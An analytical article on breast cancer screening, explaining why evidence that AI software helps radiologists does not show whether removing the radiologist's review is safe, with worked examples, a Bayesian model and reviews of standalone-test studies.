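# Why evidence about assisted AI performance does not transfer to autonomous deployment: lessons from radiology

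## Breast screening, computer aids and the three quantities to measure

Breast screening programmes invite women without symptoms for a mammogram, an X-ray of the breasts, so that doctors can find cancer early. A radiologist, a doctor who specialises in medical images, looks at each mammogram and decides whether the woman needs further tests. Nearly all mammograms are normal. Since the late 1990s manufacturers have sold software to help with this work, and the radiologist usually sees the software's output before making the decision. Some hospitals and companies now want to act on the software's output without a radiologist checking it. Much of their evidence comes from the older arrangement, in which a radiologist makes the decision.

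Mitchell Katz, who runs NYC Health + Hospitals, the largest public hospital system in the United States, made such a proposal at a forum on 25 March 2026. According to Radiology Business' *CEO of America's largest public hospital system says he's ready to replace...*, Katz would let software do the first read and have radiologists check only the mammograms it flags as abnormal, once regulations allow it. David Lubarsky, who runs the Westchester Medical Center Health Network, told the same audience that a negative result from the AI in use there is wrong only about 3 times in 10,000 for women not at high risk. Mohammed Suhail, a radiologist in San Diego, replied that AI-only reading "would immediately result in patient harm and death". None of the three estimated how many cancers radiologists would catch among the mammograms that the software calls normal, or how many healthy women they would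 call back in the process, and the dispute depends on both numbers.

### One reader or two

A reader is a person, usually a radiologist, who interprets an image. In the United States, one reader typically interprets each screening mammogram, while most European countries use two. Healio's *European breast cancer guidelines recommend screening every 2 to 3 years* (2019) quotes two physicians, Elmore and Lee, who put the American false-positive rate at two to three times that of some European countries. The European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis* favor double reading over single reading and rate the evidence for this as moderately certain.

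Double reading needs a rule for disagreements. *Finding the optimal recall rate in breast cancer screening* (van der Waal, Abbey and colleagues, 2026) explains that in the Netherlands the second reader may look again knowing what the first decided, the two may talk until they agree, or a third radiologist may decide (arbitration). The programme in Córdoba, Spain, skips this step and recalls a woman if either reader is suspicious, according to *Interval cancer in the Córdoba Breast Tomosynthesis Screening Trial (CBTST)*.

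The rule for combining two readers' decisions matters a good deal. *Interobserver variability of recall decisions between mammography readers* (Quinn, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2026) analysed the screens of 401,682 English women from 2012 to 2014, each read independently by two people. Among the 86,287 women attending their first screen, the first reader wanted further tests for 9.57% and the second reader for 8.86%, but after arbitration the programme recalled only 7.52%. The two readers disagreed about 5,542 of these women. Assuming that every woman both readers wanted to recall was recalled, arbitration decided against recall in about three-quarters of the disputed cases. Of the 1,279 women in this group diagnosed with cancer by the end of the next screening round, the second reader flagged 80 whom the first reader had passed as normal.

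Recalling a woman means calling her back for further tests. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, says these may be more imaging, a biopsy (taking a tissue sample for the laboratory) or a follow-up after a short wait. A recall that ends with no cancer diagnosis is a false positive. False positives cost money, cause anxiety and lead some women to skip later screening rounds.

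Missed cancers take longer to discover than false positives. An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose after a negative screen and before the next screen is due. Some interval cancers were visible on the mammogram but the readers missed them, while others grew afterwards. In the English data, there were about 2 interval cancers per 1,000 women over the three years between screens. UCLA Health, describing an American trial called PRISM, notes that false positives become apparent within a few months, as women return for tests, while researchers have to follow patients through cancer registries to find false negatives. A hospital that stopped checking its software's normal results would therefore learn how its recall rate had changed well before it learned whether it was missing more cancers.

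### Measures of accuracy

The Dutch study gives all the standard measures from a single set of readings. In 2019 van der Waal and colleagues asked 21 radiologists to rate each mammogram during their ordinary work by swiping along a scale on a tablet, from no suspicion to highest suspicion. The final data held 40,829 readings, including 315 for women who were diagnosed with breast cancer within two years. The radiologists, each judging alone, recommended recall in 921 readings, 236 of which involved a cancer.

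| Measure | Definition | Single Dutch readers |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Share of cancer cases that the reader flags | 236 of 315, or 75% |
| Specificity | Share of cancer-free cases that the reader passes as normal | 39,829 of 40,514, or 98.3% |
| Positive predictive value | Share of flagged cases that turn out to be cancer | 236 of 921, or 26% |
| Cancer detection rate | Cancers found per 1,000 screens | 5.8 |
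| Area under the ROC curve (AUC) | Chance that a random cancer case gets a higher suspicion score than a random cancer-free case | 0.91 |

Every reader, human or software, has a threshold of suspicion above which a case counts as abnormal. A lower threshold catches more cancers but also flags more healthy women. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this trade-off by plotting sensitivity against the false-positive rate (one minus specificity) as the threshold changes. The area under the curve (AUC) summarises it in one number, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. But a screening programme has to choose one point on the curve, called its operating point, and the AUC doesn't show the consequences of that choice. Van der Waal and colleagues estimate that Dutch readers would find another 0.29 cancers per 1,000 screens if they flagged one percentage point more of their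 cases, and would find 0.65 fewer if they flagged one point less.

*National Performance Benchmarks for Screening Digital Breast Tomosynthesis* (Onega, Kerlikowske, Lee and colleagues, 2023) examined 458,175 American screens with tomosynthesis, a form of mammography that builds a layered image of the breast. Radiologists recalled 8.3% of women, with a sensitivity of 87.4% and a specificity of 92.2%. The higher sensitivity does not show that American radiologists are better readers than the Dutch, because they recall more than three times as large a share of women. The American study also counted only cancers that appeared within 12 months, while the Dutch follow-up lasted two years, which gives missed cancers more time to surface.

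Positive predictive value and detection rate also depend on how common cancer is among the women screened, and so does the share of negative results that are wrong, which is what Lubarsky's figure of 3 in 10,000 describes. In the American benchmark data, about 66 screens in 10,000 involved a cancer, so a program that called every mammogram normal would find no cancers but be wrong only about 66 times in 10,000. Radiologists in the same data missed about 8 cancers per 10,000 screens. Lubarsky's lower figure would be impressive if both figures counted the same thing in similar women. But the quoted remark includes no length of follow-up or recall rate, and it is unclear whether the negative results came from the software alone or from radiologists who had seen its output.

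### What the software is there to do

The oldest computer aids, known as computer-aided detection (CAD), mark suspicious places for the radiologist to inspect and judge. Their record in everyday mammography was disappointing. Most newer products also attach a score for the level of suspicion. American regulators treat these two uses as distinct device types and have another type for software that sorts cases (Petrick, Chen and colleagues, 2023, *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States*).

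Sorting software can change the order in which cases are read or how many people read them. Software in the American triage category moves urgent cases up the queue, and a doctor still reads everything. Kristina Lång, who leads the Swedish randomised trial MASAI, told AuntMinnieEurope in *Swedish group investigates how AI can enhance breast screening* that her team uses risk scores to assign mammograms to one reader or two, and also shows the readers the software's findings.

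Software can also take the place of one of two readers. A Swedish study by Dembrower and colleagues, summarised in *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence*, compared one radiologist plus AI with the usual two radiologists. The review *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026) describes a milder version, a simulated workflow in which the software's reading counts only when it matches the first radiologist's; when the two differ, a second radiologist reads the case. In another, the software checks mammograms that two radiologists have both read as normal, and an arbitrator reviews any it flags.

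In the last role, autonomous triage, the software alone reports the cases it finds clearly normal, and people read the rest. The Berlin company Vara obtained the first European certificate for this use in mammography in September 2026. The Next Web's *Vara wins world's first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* pointed out that the company's headline study had tested a different mode of use. Under the certificate, at least one radiologist must read every examination that the software does not class as normal, MedTech Dive reports. Katz's proposal for New York would divide the reading in the same way.

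Removing one of two radiologists is a different step from removing both, and arguments about the two are easily confused. The European Commission panel suggests adding AI support to double reading and suggests against replacing double reading with a single AI-supported reader, but it calls the evidence for both suggestions very uncertain. Italy has since gone further. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Oncological prevention* reports a new Italian recommendation that two radiologists need not read every screening mammogram. In AuntMinnieEurope's *How's AI working in breast cancer screening in Europe*, the German expert Katalinic judged it justifiable to give up human double reading where AI is in use, based on MASAI and a large German study called PRAIM. In both studies a radiologist still read every mammogram, so neither tested removing the remaining radiologist.

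### The person, the software and the two together

Separating these questions means measuring three quantities. Unaided performance, H, is how well people do the task without the software. Standalone performance, A, is how well the software does the task when its output is final. Team performance, T, is how well people do the task when they see the software's output and make the final decision.

Two differences follow:

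- The **assistance gain**, T − H, is what the software adds to the person.
- The **oversight value**, T − A, is what the person adds to the software.

A hospital deciding whether to buy software for its radiologists should look at the assistance gain. If it already has the software and is considering removing the reviewer (a person whose check can change the software's output before it takes effect), it should look at the oversight value instead. The oversight value is negative when reviewers overrule the software's correct calls more often than they correct its errors, because the team then performs worse than the software would alone.

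H, A and T stand for performance on a chosen measure, and one measure is rarely enough. A radiologist who dismisses most of the software's false alarms raises specificity, but lowers sensitivity if they also occasionally dismiss a real cancer. The oversight value is then positive for specificity and negative for sensitivity, and somebody has to decide how many avoided false positives are worth a missed cancer.

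These quantities vary with the population screened, even for the same product, so each needs a stated population. English readers recalled 7.5% of women at first screens and 3.0% at later ones, where they usually have earlier images for comparison, so a result from one group is a poor guide to the other. H also varies from reader to reader. The Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium's *Performance Measures* (2026) show that only 71.5% of American radiologists who read tomosynthesis screens had recall rates within the range that experts consider acceptable.

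The operating point matters just as much. Lowering the software's threshold raises its sensitivity but also leads to more recalls, so a comparison of A with T means little unless it reports both kinds of error at the threshold the hospital will use. That threshold may also change. Vara monitors the operating point at each site and returns the site to full human reading if its signals drift outside set limits.

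Workflow is the condition that people most often leave out. In the Dutch data, a single reader caught 75% of the cancers, while double reading with consensus or arbitration caught 82% (210 of 256). Both figures are valid values of H, for different workflows. T also depends on the number of readers, whether they see the software's output before or after forming their own view, and who settles disagreements. In the New York plan, the software's output would be final only for the mammograms it classifies as normal. Reviewers could change those results only by adding recalls, so the value of oversight there is the extra cancers they would find, weighed against the extra false positives.

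Most studies of assistance report only T − H. In the usual two-arm design, described by Petrick and colleagues, readers interpret images with and without the software, and researchers compare the results. PRISM makes the same comparison in live screening by randomly assigning mammograms to reading with or without AI, with a radiologist making every final decision. *Impact of real-life use of artificial intelligence as support for human reading* is a typical example from a screening programme. Readers with AI support found 9.0 cancers per 1,000 screens, against 5.8 in a control group without it, and recalled 6.1% of women against 5.4%. The gain from assistance is 3.2 cancers per 1,000 screens, with an increase of 0.7 percentage points in recalls. None of these four results measures A, so we cannot use them to work out what the software would have found by itself.

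Many studies have measured A. The 2026 review *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* criticizes most studies in the field for testing algorithms without the radiologists who will use them. If A comes from one of these studies and T from a study of assistance, subtracting one from the other will usually capture differences in patients, thresholds and reading arrangements as well as the reviewer's contribution.

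## Theory: why a gain from assistance does not settle whether the reviewer is needed

Even if researchers measured the assistance gain perfectly, with the right patients and the right threshold, they would still not know the oversight value. An invented example with two software systems shows why.

### Two systems with the same gain

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 women with breast cancer, readers working alone find 800 of the cancers. With help from either System X or System Y, they find 860. A study that compares assisted with unassisted reading would report the same gain of 60 cancers for both systems, even though the systems themselves are very different.

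| Cancers, out of 1,000 | System X | System Y |
|---|---|---|
| Reader and software would each find | 540 | 740 |
| Only the software would find | 60 | 160 |
| Only the reader would find | 260 | 60 |
| Neither would find | 140 | 40 |
| **Software alone finds (A)** | **600** | **900** |
| Software-only cancers that the reader accepts | 60 | 60 |
| **Assisted reader finds (T)** | **860** | **860** |

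System X is a mediocre detector, but the readers accept all of the few cancers it finds that they would miss on their own. If a hospital let X decide alone, it would lose the 260 cancers that only the readers find. System Y is a better detector than the readers, but they trust it too little. It finds 160 cancers that they would miss on their own, of which they accept 60 and dismiss 100. The readers also find 60 cancers that Y misses, so letting Y decide alone would gain 100 cancers and lose 60, a net gain of 40. The oversight value is +260 with X and −40 with Y.

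The two differences are related by T − A = (T − H) + (H − A). An assistance study measures T − H. The other term, H − A, is 200 for X and −100 for Y, and nothing in the study indicates which value applies.

The example favors assistance by assuming that readers still find every cancer they would have found alone. Real readers may drop a correct suspicion because the software marked nothing there. Povyakalo, Alberdi and Strigini (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, warn that computer aids can make decisions worse and that common assessment methods may miss this. A net gain of 60 cancers could be 100 found only with the software's help minus 40 missed because of it.

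### False alarms and the price of a missed cancer

Now suppose the 1,000 cancers occurred among 150,000 women screened, which is close to the American rate. Readers alone recall 7,000 of the 149,000 women without cancer. Either system would flag 9,000 of them, including 3,000 of the women the readers recall. Assisted readers dismiss 5,000 of the other 6,000 flags and recall the remaining 1,000 women. They still recall all 7,000 women they would have recalled alone, including the 4,000 the system did not flag, so their needless recalls total 8,000.

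With X, the reviewer is clearly worth keeping, because removal would lose 260 cancers and add 1,000 needless recalls. With Y, removal would find 40 more cancers but add 1,000 needless recalls, or 25 for each extra cancer. The choice then depends on *w*, the number of needless recalls that a screening programme considers as bad as one missed cancer. Counted in needless recalls, the reviewer's net benefit is 260*w* + 1,000 with X and 1,000 − 40*w* with Y. A programme using Y should therefore keep the reviewer if *w* is below 25 and let Y decide alone if it is above 25. Plain accuracy, the share of all cases decided correctly, counts a missed cancer and a needless recall equally, which sets *w* at 1. By that measure the reviewer looks very useful even with Y, because 960 more women get the right result.

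Real exchange rates can be lower than 25. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, ran Google's mammography software on 115,973 past British screens. The software flagged 6.5% of the women and caught 9.33 cancers per 1,000 women, while the first human reader flagged 5.5% and caught 7.54 per 1,000. That is roughly five needless recalls for each extra cancer caught. This rate somewhat overstates the software's benefit, because it counts any cancer that doctors diagnosed within 39 months, and an early recall would not necessarily have confirmed all of them. It also compares A with H, so it can't be used to calculate oversight value.

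Under Katz's plan for New York, radiologists would read only the flagged mammograms, which gives a third set of numbers. The table assumes that radiologists treat flagged mammograms as they did before.

| Who decides, with System Y | Cancers found | Needless recalls |
|---|---|---|
| Reader alone | 800 | 7,000 |
| Assisted reader, on every mammogram | 860 | 8,000 |
| Y, on every mammogram | 900 | 9,000 |
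| Y on the mammograms it calls normal, assisted reader on the rest | 800 | 4,000 |

Dividing the work this way finds fewer cancers than either assisted reading or Y alone. Reviewers no longer read the cases the software calls normal, where they would have caught 60 cancers it missed, but they still read the cases it flags, where they dismiss 100 real cancers. The division also halves the needless recalls compared with assisted reading, and some programmes might think that a fair trade for missing 60 cancers. Whether to trust the software's normal results and whether to trust its alarms are separate decisions, and a single oversight value for the whole system can obscure the difference.

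### The joint table of human and software errors

*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) generalizes this way of counting cases. It sorts cases into eight patterns by whether the person was right before seeing the software's output, whether the software was right, and whether the final decision was right. The last two columns of the table show the paper's counts from two medical experiments, one on heart tracings (ECGs) and one on video clips of growths in the bowel.

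| Person alone | Software | Final decision | Effect on T − H | Effect on T − A | ECG | Bowel clips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | right | right | + | 0 | 71 | 827 |
| right | wrong | wrong | − | 0 | 12 | 540 |
| right | wrong | right | 0 | + | 71 | 954 |
| wrong | right | wrong | 0 | − | 102 | 251 |
| wrong | wrong | right | + | + | 1 | 245 |
| right | right | wrong | − | − | 0 | 173 |
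| right | right | right | 0 | 0 | 415 | 6,464 |
| wrong | wrong | wrong | 0 | 0 | 168 | 1,126 |

T counts the cases in which the final decision is right, and A counts those in which the software is right. Cases where both are right cancel when one subtracts A from T, which leaves:

T − A = software errors that the reviewer corrects − correct software outputs that the reviewer overturns

By the same cancellation, T − H is the person's errors that assistance corrects, minus the correct judgements that it turns into errors. People seldom change their judgement when the software agrees with it. If they never do, the fifth and sixth rows are empty and no row affects both differences, so a researcher who reports only T − H leaves out every case that determines T − A.

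In the ECG experiment, assistance raised clinicians' accuracy by 7.1 percentage points, but the assisted clinicians were still 3.6 points less accurate than the software alone. In the bowel experiment, assistance raised accuracy by only 3.4 points, but the assisted clinicians were 7.3 points more accurate than the software alone. Assistance raised accuracy in all seven such datasets tabulated by Campagner and colleagues, but the oversight value, calculated from their counts, was positive in only three.

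That ratio is weak evidence about medicine at large. The researchers used simulated AI in five of the seven experiments, including all four with a negative oversight value, and they chose the cases. Accuracy also weighs both kinds of error equally. But the experiments show that both situations, X and Y, can arise with real clinicians.

Campagner and colleagues blame the negative results on a "dominance trap", in which strong software discourages people from correcting it. The ECG counts suggest a different problem, since most of the damage came from clinicians rejecting good advice, as with System Y. They kept a wrong answer in 102 of the 173 cases where only the software was right, and gave up a right answer in 12 of the 83 cases where only they were right.

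### Why overlap matters more than the averages

Suppose a reader finds 800 of 1,000 cancers and the software finds 900. These totals don't determine how many cancers only the reader would find, which could be anywhere from 0 to 100. If the software finds all 800 that the reader finds, a reviewer has nothing to add. But a reviewer could in principle catch all 100 of the software's misses if the two never miss the same cancer.

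An AI system and human readers can find the same number of cancers but miss different ones. In *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms*, Kühl, Elhakim and colleagues (2023) ran a commercial AI system on 249,402 past Danish screens, with one of its thresholds set to match the sensitivity of the first human readers. Of 2,033 cancers, the readers had found 1,291 and the AI found 1,292. But they disagreed on 23% of the cancers, so each found roughly 230 that the other missed. If their misses had been unrelated, they would have disagreed on 46%, so they also missed many of the same cancers. Some of those were probably invisible on the mammogram.

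The readers found more of the screen-detected cancers (1,252 of 1,475, against the software's 1,166), while the software found more of the interval cancers (126 of 558, against the readers' 39). Part of this difference comes from the definition, since a cancer counts as screen-detected only if radiologists recalled the woman. The Danish readers never saw the software's output, so the data fill in the first two columns of the joint table but not the third, and nobody knows how many of the software's 230 extra cancers an assisted reader would have accepted.

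Net figures also don't show which patients gain and which lose. When Kelly and colleagues simulated replacing one of two human readers with software, the new pairing caught 231 cancers that the two humans had missed, but missed 40 that they had caught. The researchers classed 35 of those 40 as high-risk.

Overlap can even reverse the ranking of two software upgrades. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, analysed a reader using mammography CAD as an engineer would analyse a machine with two parts. In their made-up example, 90% of cancers are easy and 10% are difficult. The CAD program fails to mark 7% of the easy ones and 41% of the difficult ones. Readers miss 14% of the easy cancers it marks and 18% of those it doesn't. The marks matter much more for difficult cancers, where readers miss 40% of those marked and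 90% of those unmarked. Overall, the assisted readers miss 18.9% of cancers.

The designers can cut the program's failures tenfold on either the easy cancers or the difficult ones, but not both. Improving it on the easy cancers lowers its overall failure rate from 10.4% to 4.7%, while improving it on the difficult ones lowers the rate only to 6.7%. A test of the program by itself would therefore favour the first upgrade. But assisted readers miss fewer cancers with the second, 17.1% compared with 18.7%, because it helps where readers need help. This difference depends on the covariance between the program's chance of failing on a case and the effect of that failure on the reader, which the averages leave out. The calculation assumes that readers respond to the program's marks as they did before the upgrade, and Strigini and colleagues note that a better program might make them less attentive.

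No rule for combining the two opinions is guaranteed to solve this problem. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) considers people or programs whose stated probabilities are calibrated, meaning that of all the cases given a 90% chance of cancer, 90% do have cancer. It proves that any fixed rule for turning these probabilities into a yes or no will, in some situation, be less accurate than even the least accurate party, unless the rule essentially always follows the same party. This can happen because calibration holds only on average. Software that is right in 90% of its confident cases may be right far less often in the confident cases where the radiologist disagrees, and those are the cases that need a decision.

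The theorem's one exception is that it is always safe to follow a calibrated party who is completely certain. A reviewer who steps in only for obvious errors comes close to this. The theorem covers the worst case, so it doesn't imply that combining opinions usually fails. To know whether combining them will work, an evaluator needs data on both parties' judgements of the same cases.

### A Bayesian model of shared information

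*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) offers one explanation for why an assisted person would do worse than the software they are using. In its model, a person and a program each see part of a large pool of clues and use what they see to estimate the same unknown quantity. The clues that only the person sees are the person's private information. In screening, these might include earlier mammograms and clinical history, neither of which the Danish software used. The overlap, written λ, is the share of the program's clues that the person already has.

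A perfectly rational person would recognise the repeated clues and discount them. They would never lose by seeing the software's output and would never do worse than the software alone, so for them the oversight value can't be negative. The more realistic person in the model shows correlation neglect, which means they treat the software's output as independent evidence and count the shared clues twice.

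In an example from the paper, a disease affects one person in 1,000, and a doctor and a program each flag 70% of the sick and 1% of the healthy. A single flag means a 6.5% chance of disease, and two independent flags mean an 83% chance. But if the program only repeats the doctor's evidence and flags the same people, two flags still mean a 6.5% chance, and a doctor who treats the flags as independent will wrongly believe it is 83%.

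The model measures the quality of evidence by its precision, which is one divided by the variance of its error. Let τ₀ be the precision of what everyone knows beforehand, τ_H that of the person's evidence and τ_A that of the software's, and let S be the sum of the three. The average squared errors are:

- Person alone: 1/(τ₀ + τ_H)
- Software alone: 1/(τ₀ + τ_A)
- Assisted person: 1/S + 2λτ_A/S²

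The assisted person averages the prior estimate, their own evidence and the software's output, weighting each by its precision. If the three were independent, the error would be 1/S. The shared clues give the person's errors and the software's errors a covariance of λ/τ_H, which adds the second term.

Amin and colleagues distinguish four regimes. Augmentation means the assisted person does better than the person alone (T − H is positive), and impairment means the assisted person does worse. Complementarity means the assisted person does better than both the person alone and the software alone, and automation means the software alone does best. Augmentation and automation can occur together, as they do with System Y. The table applies the formulas with τ₀ and τ_H both set to 1; lower errors are better.

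| Overlap λ | Software precision τ_A | Person alone | Assisted person | Software alone | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 1.0 | 0.500 | 0.433 | 0.500 | Assisted person |
| 0.45 | 2.0 | 0.500 | 0.363 | 0.333 | Software |
| 0.67 | 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.507 | 0.667 | Person alone |
| 0.67 | 1.0 | 0.500 | 0.482 | 0.500 | Assisted person |
| 0.67 | 1.3 | 0.500 | 0.463 | 0.435 | Software |
| 0.85 | 1.1 | 0.500 | 0.517 | 0.476 | Software |

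In the first two rows, better software raises the assistance gain from 0.067 to 0.138 and lowers the oversight value from +0.067 to −0.029. A hospital that measured only the gain would see its reviewers doing better with the software, but would not see that they had begun to make the software's results worse.

The boundaries between the regimes depend mainly on overlap. Assistance always helps when λ is below ½. When λ is above ½, assistance helps only if τ_A exceeds (τ₀ + τ_H)(2λ − 1), and weaker software does harm. When λ exceeds ½ + τ_H/(2(τ₀ + τ_H)), which is 0.75 in the table, the assisted person is never the best choice. The software alone beats the assisted person when 2λτ_A(τ₀ + τ_A) exceeds τ_H·S.

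Amin and colleagues conclude that automation is inevitable if software keeps improving and people do not learn to use it better. Their own assumptions limit this claim. Overlap cannot exceed τ_H/τ_A, because the program cannot share more clues than the person has. With λ at 0.67 and τ_H at 1, software precision can therefore rise only to about 1.5 before the overlap has to fall. More importantly, the images may not contain enough clues for automation. Suppose everything the software could learn from them amounts to a precision of 0.4, and the person already knows half of it. Automation would require a precision above 1.41, which no improvement in engineering could achieve. Under the model, radiologists are worth keeping if they have enough information that never reaches the software.

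The model also differs from a screening clinic in several ways. It assumes a quantity that follows a bell curve and measures performance by squared error, whereas screening involves a rare disease, a yes-or-no decision and two kinds of error with unequal consequences. It assumes the person knows exactly how reliable they and the software each are, which few radiologists do. It includes only one person, with no second reader or arbitrator, and that person never tires, learns or pays less attention because the software is there. It represents overlap as a single number, so it cannot separate easy cancers from difficult ones, a difference that determined the result in the CAD example. The only bias it includes is correlation neglect. Amin and colleagues leave distrust of algorithms for later work, although distrust would explain more directly the dismissed cancers in System Y and the rejected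 advice in the ECG experiment. They also leave measuring λ to others, and without its value nobody can tell which regime a particular mammography product is in.

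## Tests of the software on its own

Standalone performance, A, is the easiest of the three quantities to measure because it takes none of the radiologists' time. Researchers run the software on old mammograms and compare its output with what later happened to the women. The 2026 test of Google's software by Kelly and colleagues, which used mammograms from Britain's National Health Service (NHS), is one of the most careful of these studies. It shows how much the result depends on choices researchers make before they run the software.

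### How a standalone test works

To test the software, Kelly and colleagues drew 25,000 women aged 50 to 70 at random from each of five screening services, most of them screened in 2015 or 2016. They needed a later screen or a cancer diagnosis within 39 months to trace each woman's health, and they replaced most women who had neither with similar women who could be traced. They also replaced anyone whose images Google had already used to train or test the software. Local records of interval cancers were incomplete, so they added known cases until each service matched its nationally reported rate. After they excluded women with breast implants, poor images or non-standard views, 115,973 remained. This sample is close to an ordinary screening population, whereas an enriched case set contains far more disease than the population it represents.

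The reference standard, which determines who had cancer, used 39 months of follow-up. British women attend screening every three years, so this period includes the next screen. By this standard, 2,001 women had cancer. The original screen found 876 of the cancers, 336 appeared between screens, and the next screen found 789.

The software produces a score, and somebody has to choose the threshold. Kelly and colleagues chose one for each service, using earlier images from other women, and aimed for the highest sensitivity that the service could cope with. Separate images matter because a threshold tuned on the test cases will fit the peculiarities of those cases and make the software look better than it is. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues, 2026) compared nine tests and found that the threshold was tuned on the test data in two,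 matched to a human reader's specificity in three, and set at the manufacturer's or the program's own cut-off in four.

Kelly and colleagues compared the software with the decisions that NHS readers made at the time. They chose the first reader as the main comparator because they considered that the fairest match with a typical reader. In four of the five services, the second reader could see the first reader's decision.

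The software flagged about 1,082 of the 2,001 cancers, a sensitivity of 0.541, while the first readers flagged about 874, or 0.437. The software wrongly flagged 5.7% of the women without cancer, a specificity of 0.943, while the first readers wrongly flagged 4.8%, or 0.952. The researchers had agreed beforehand to call the software "noninferior" if it was less than five percentage points worse. That is a loose test for specificity, because software that wrongly flagged almost twice as many women as the first readers did would still have passed.

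A single first reader is also too weak a comparator if the proposal is to remove people altogether. After second reading and arbitration, the five services recalled 4.0% of women, and those recalls included 8.03 cancers per 1,000 women. The software's recall rate was 6.5%, and its recalls included 9.33 cancers per 1,000 women. Each extra cancer that the software flagged came with about 18 needless recalls when compared with the full human process, up from about five when compared with the first reader.

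The averages combine first and later screens, where the results differed greatly. Among women attending for the first time, the software recalled 7.1% and flagged slightly more cancers than the first reader, who recalled 11.8%. At later screens the software still flagged the most cancers, but it also recalled the most women. Readers can compare a later screen with earlier images, but this software analyses only the four current ones.

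### What counts as a cancer

A sensitivity of 0.541 looks poor compared with the 80% or 90% that manufacturers and researchers often report. Most of the gap comes from the reference standard. The counts in this table were calculated from the percentages that Kelly and colleagues give.

| Cancers counted | Number | Flagged by the software | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found at the original screen | 876 | 800 | 0.913 |
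| Found between screens | 336 | 84 | 0.250 |
| Found at the next screen | 789 | 198 | 0.251 |
| All | 2,001 | 1,082 | 0.541 |

If only screen-detected cancers count, the same software with the same thresholds has a sensitivity of 0.913. But the readers recalled every woman with a screen-detected cancer, so the screening service as a whole has a sensitivity of 1 by definition, and the software can at best match it.

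*Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system* (Hovda, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) found the same effect in a much larger test. Vara's software, run on just over a million Norwegian examinations, had an AUC of 0.974 when only screen-detected cancers counted and 0.921 when interval cancers counted too. The study also tried letting the software clear the 70% of examinations with the lowest scores, which included 107 screen-detected cancers and 625 interval cancers. The software's normal results were wrong about 1.5 times in 10,000 counting only screen-detected cancers, and about 10 times in 10,000 counting both. Lubarsky's "3 in 10,000" for the AI at his hospitals could be excellent or unremarkable, depending on which cancers he counted.

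*Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)* (Zeng, Houssami and colleagues, 2024) reviewed seven standalone tests covering 447,676 examinations. Two of these tests used the same version of a program called Transpara at the same threshold. Balta and colleagues, in Germany, counted only screen-detected cancers and reported 9 misses in nearly 17,900 examinations. Raya-Povedano and colleagues, in Spain, also counted interval cancers, which are those that appeared within two years, and reported 13 misses in 15,987 examinations, all of them interval cancers. The software caught 100 of the 113 cancers in the Spanish test, but the result would have been 98 out of 98 if the team had counted only screen-detected cancers.

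Zeng and colleagues also found fewer false positives in the tests that counted interval cancers. They reason, correctly, that longer follow-up shows some flags on women whom the readers had passed to be right, but this can explain very little of the difference. The software wrongly flagged 34% of examinations in the German data and 28% in the Spanish, yet only two of the Spanish flags were on women with interval cancers. Reclassifying two flags among 16,000 examinations changes the rate by almost nothing, so the gap must come mainly from other differences between the two studies, such as the women or the equipment. The reference standard therefore affects the count of missed cancers far more than the count of false alarms.

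The right length of follow-up is harder to settle. Schurz, Solander and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography*, tested three AI systems on Swedish mammograms and scored the original double reading against four follow-up periods. The radiologists' sensitivity was 93% at 12 months, 73% at 24, 54% at 36 and 33% at 48. All three systems did worse than the radiologists at 12 and 24 months and about as well at 36. Schurz and colleagues conclude that 36 months is the shortest period that avoids a bias towards radiologists. This argument is partly circular, because a tie at 36 months shows that the period is fair only if the software and the radiologists are equally good, which the test was meant to find out.

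Long follow-up also includes cancers that were too small to see, or did not exist, when the woman had her mammogram. The software may flag such a case by luck or only because the breast looks high-risk. One check is whether it marked the right place. In the NHS test, it marked the correct breast in 88% of the interval cancers it flagged, but the precise lesion in only 58%. *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* describes a smaller set of 46 interval cancers. The software marked the right place in 16 and the wrong place in 11, but all 27 would count as detections in a test that scores whole examinations.

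### Flags that nobody follows up

Suppose the software flags a woman whose images both readers judged normal. In a test on old images, she had no biopsy at the time and cannot be called back now, so she counts as a false positive unless a cancer surfaces during follow-up. This verification bias occurs because whether a case gets a definitive answer depends on the human readers, who are themselves being compared with the software.

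Follow-up in these tests depends on the readers' decisions, which usually counts against the software. When readers recall a woman, doctors investigate at once and may find a slow-growing cancer that would have caused no symptoms for years. That cancer counts as a success for the readers and, if the software did not flag it, as a miss for the software. A similar cancer that only the software flagged may never enter the data.

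Acting on the software's flags reduces the bias. De Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, did this for 10,889 women in the Aberdeen area. Two people read each mammogram as usual, without seeing the software's output, and found 106 cancers. The software also flagged 1,345 women whom the readers had not recalled. Readers looked at these women's mammograms again with the software's marks and recalled 55 women, of whom 11 had cancer. A test scored against the routine screening results would have counted the software's flags for these 11 women as mistakes.

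The remaining 1,290 women had no further tests. In just over half of these cases, the readers explained that nothing had notably changed since an earlier mammogram. They may well have been right, but their judgement again decided whom doctors investigated. The three-year follow-up for interval cancers is also not yet complete, so the 11 cancers are a minimum.

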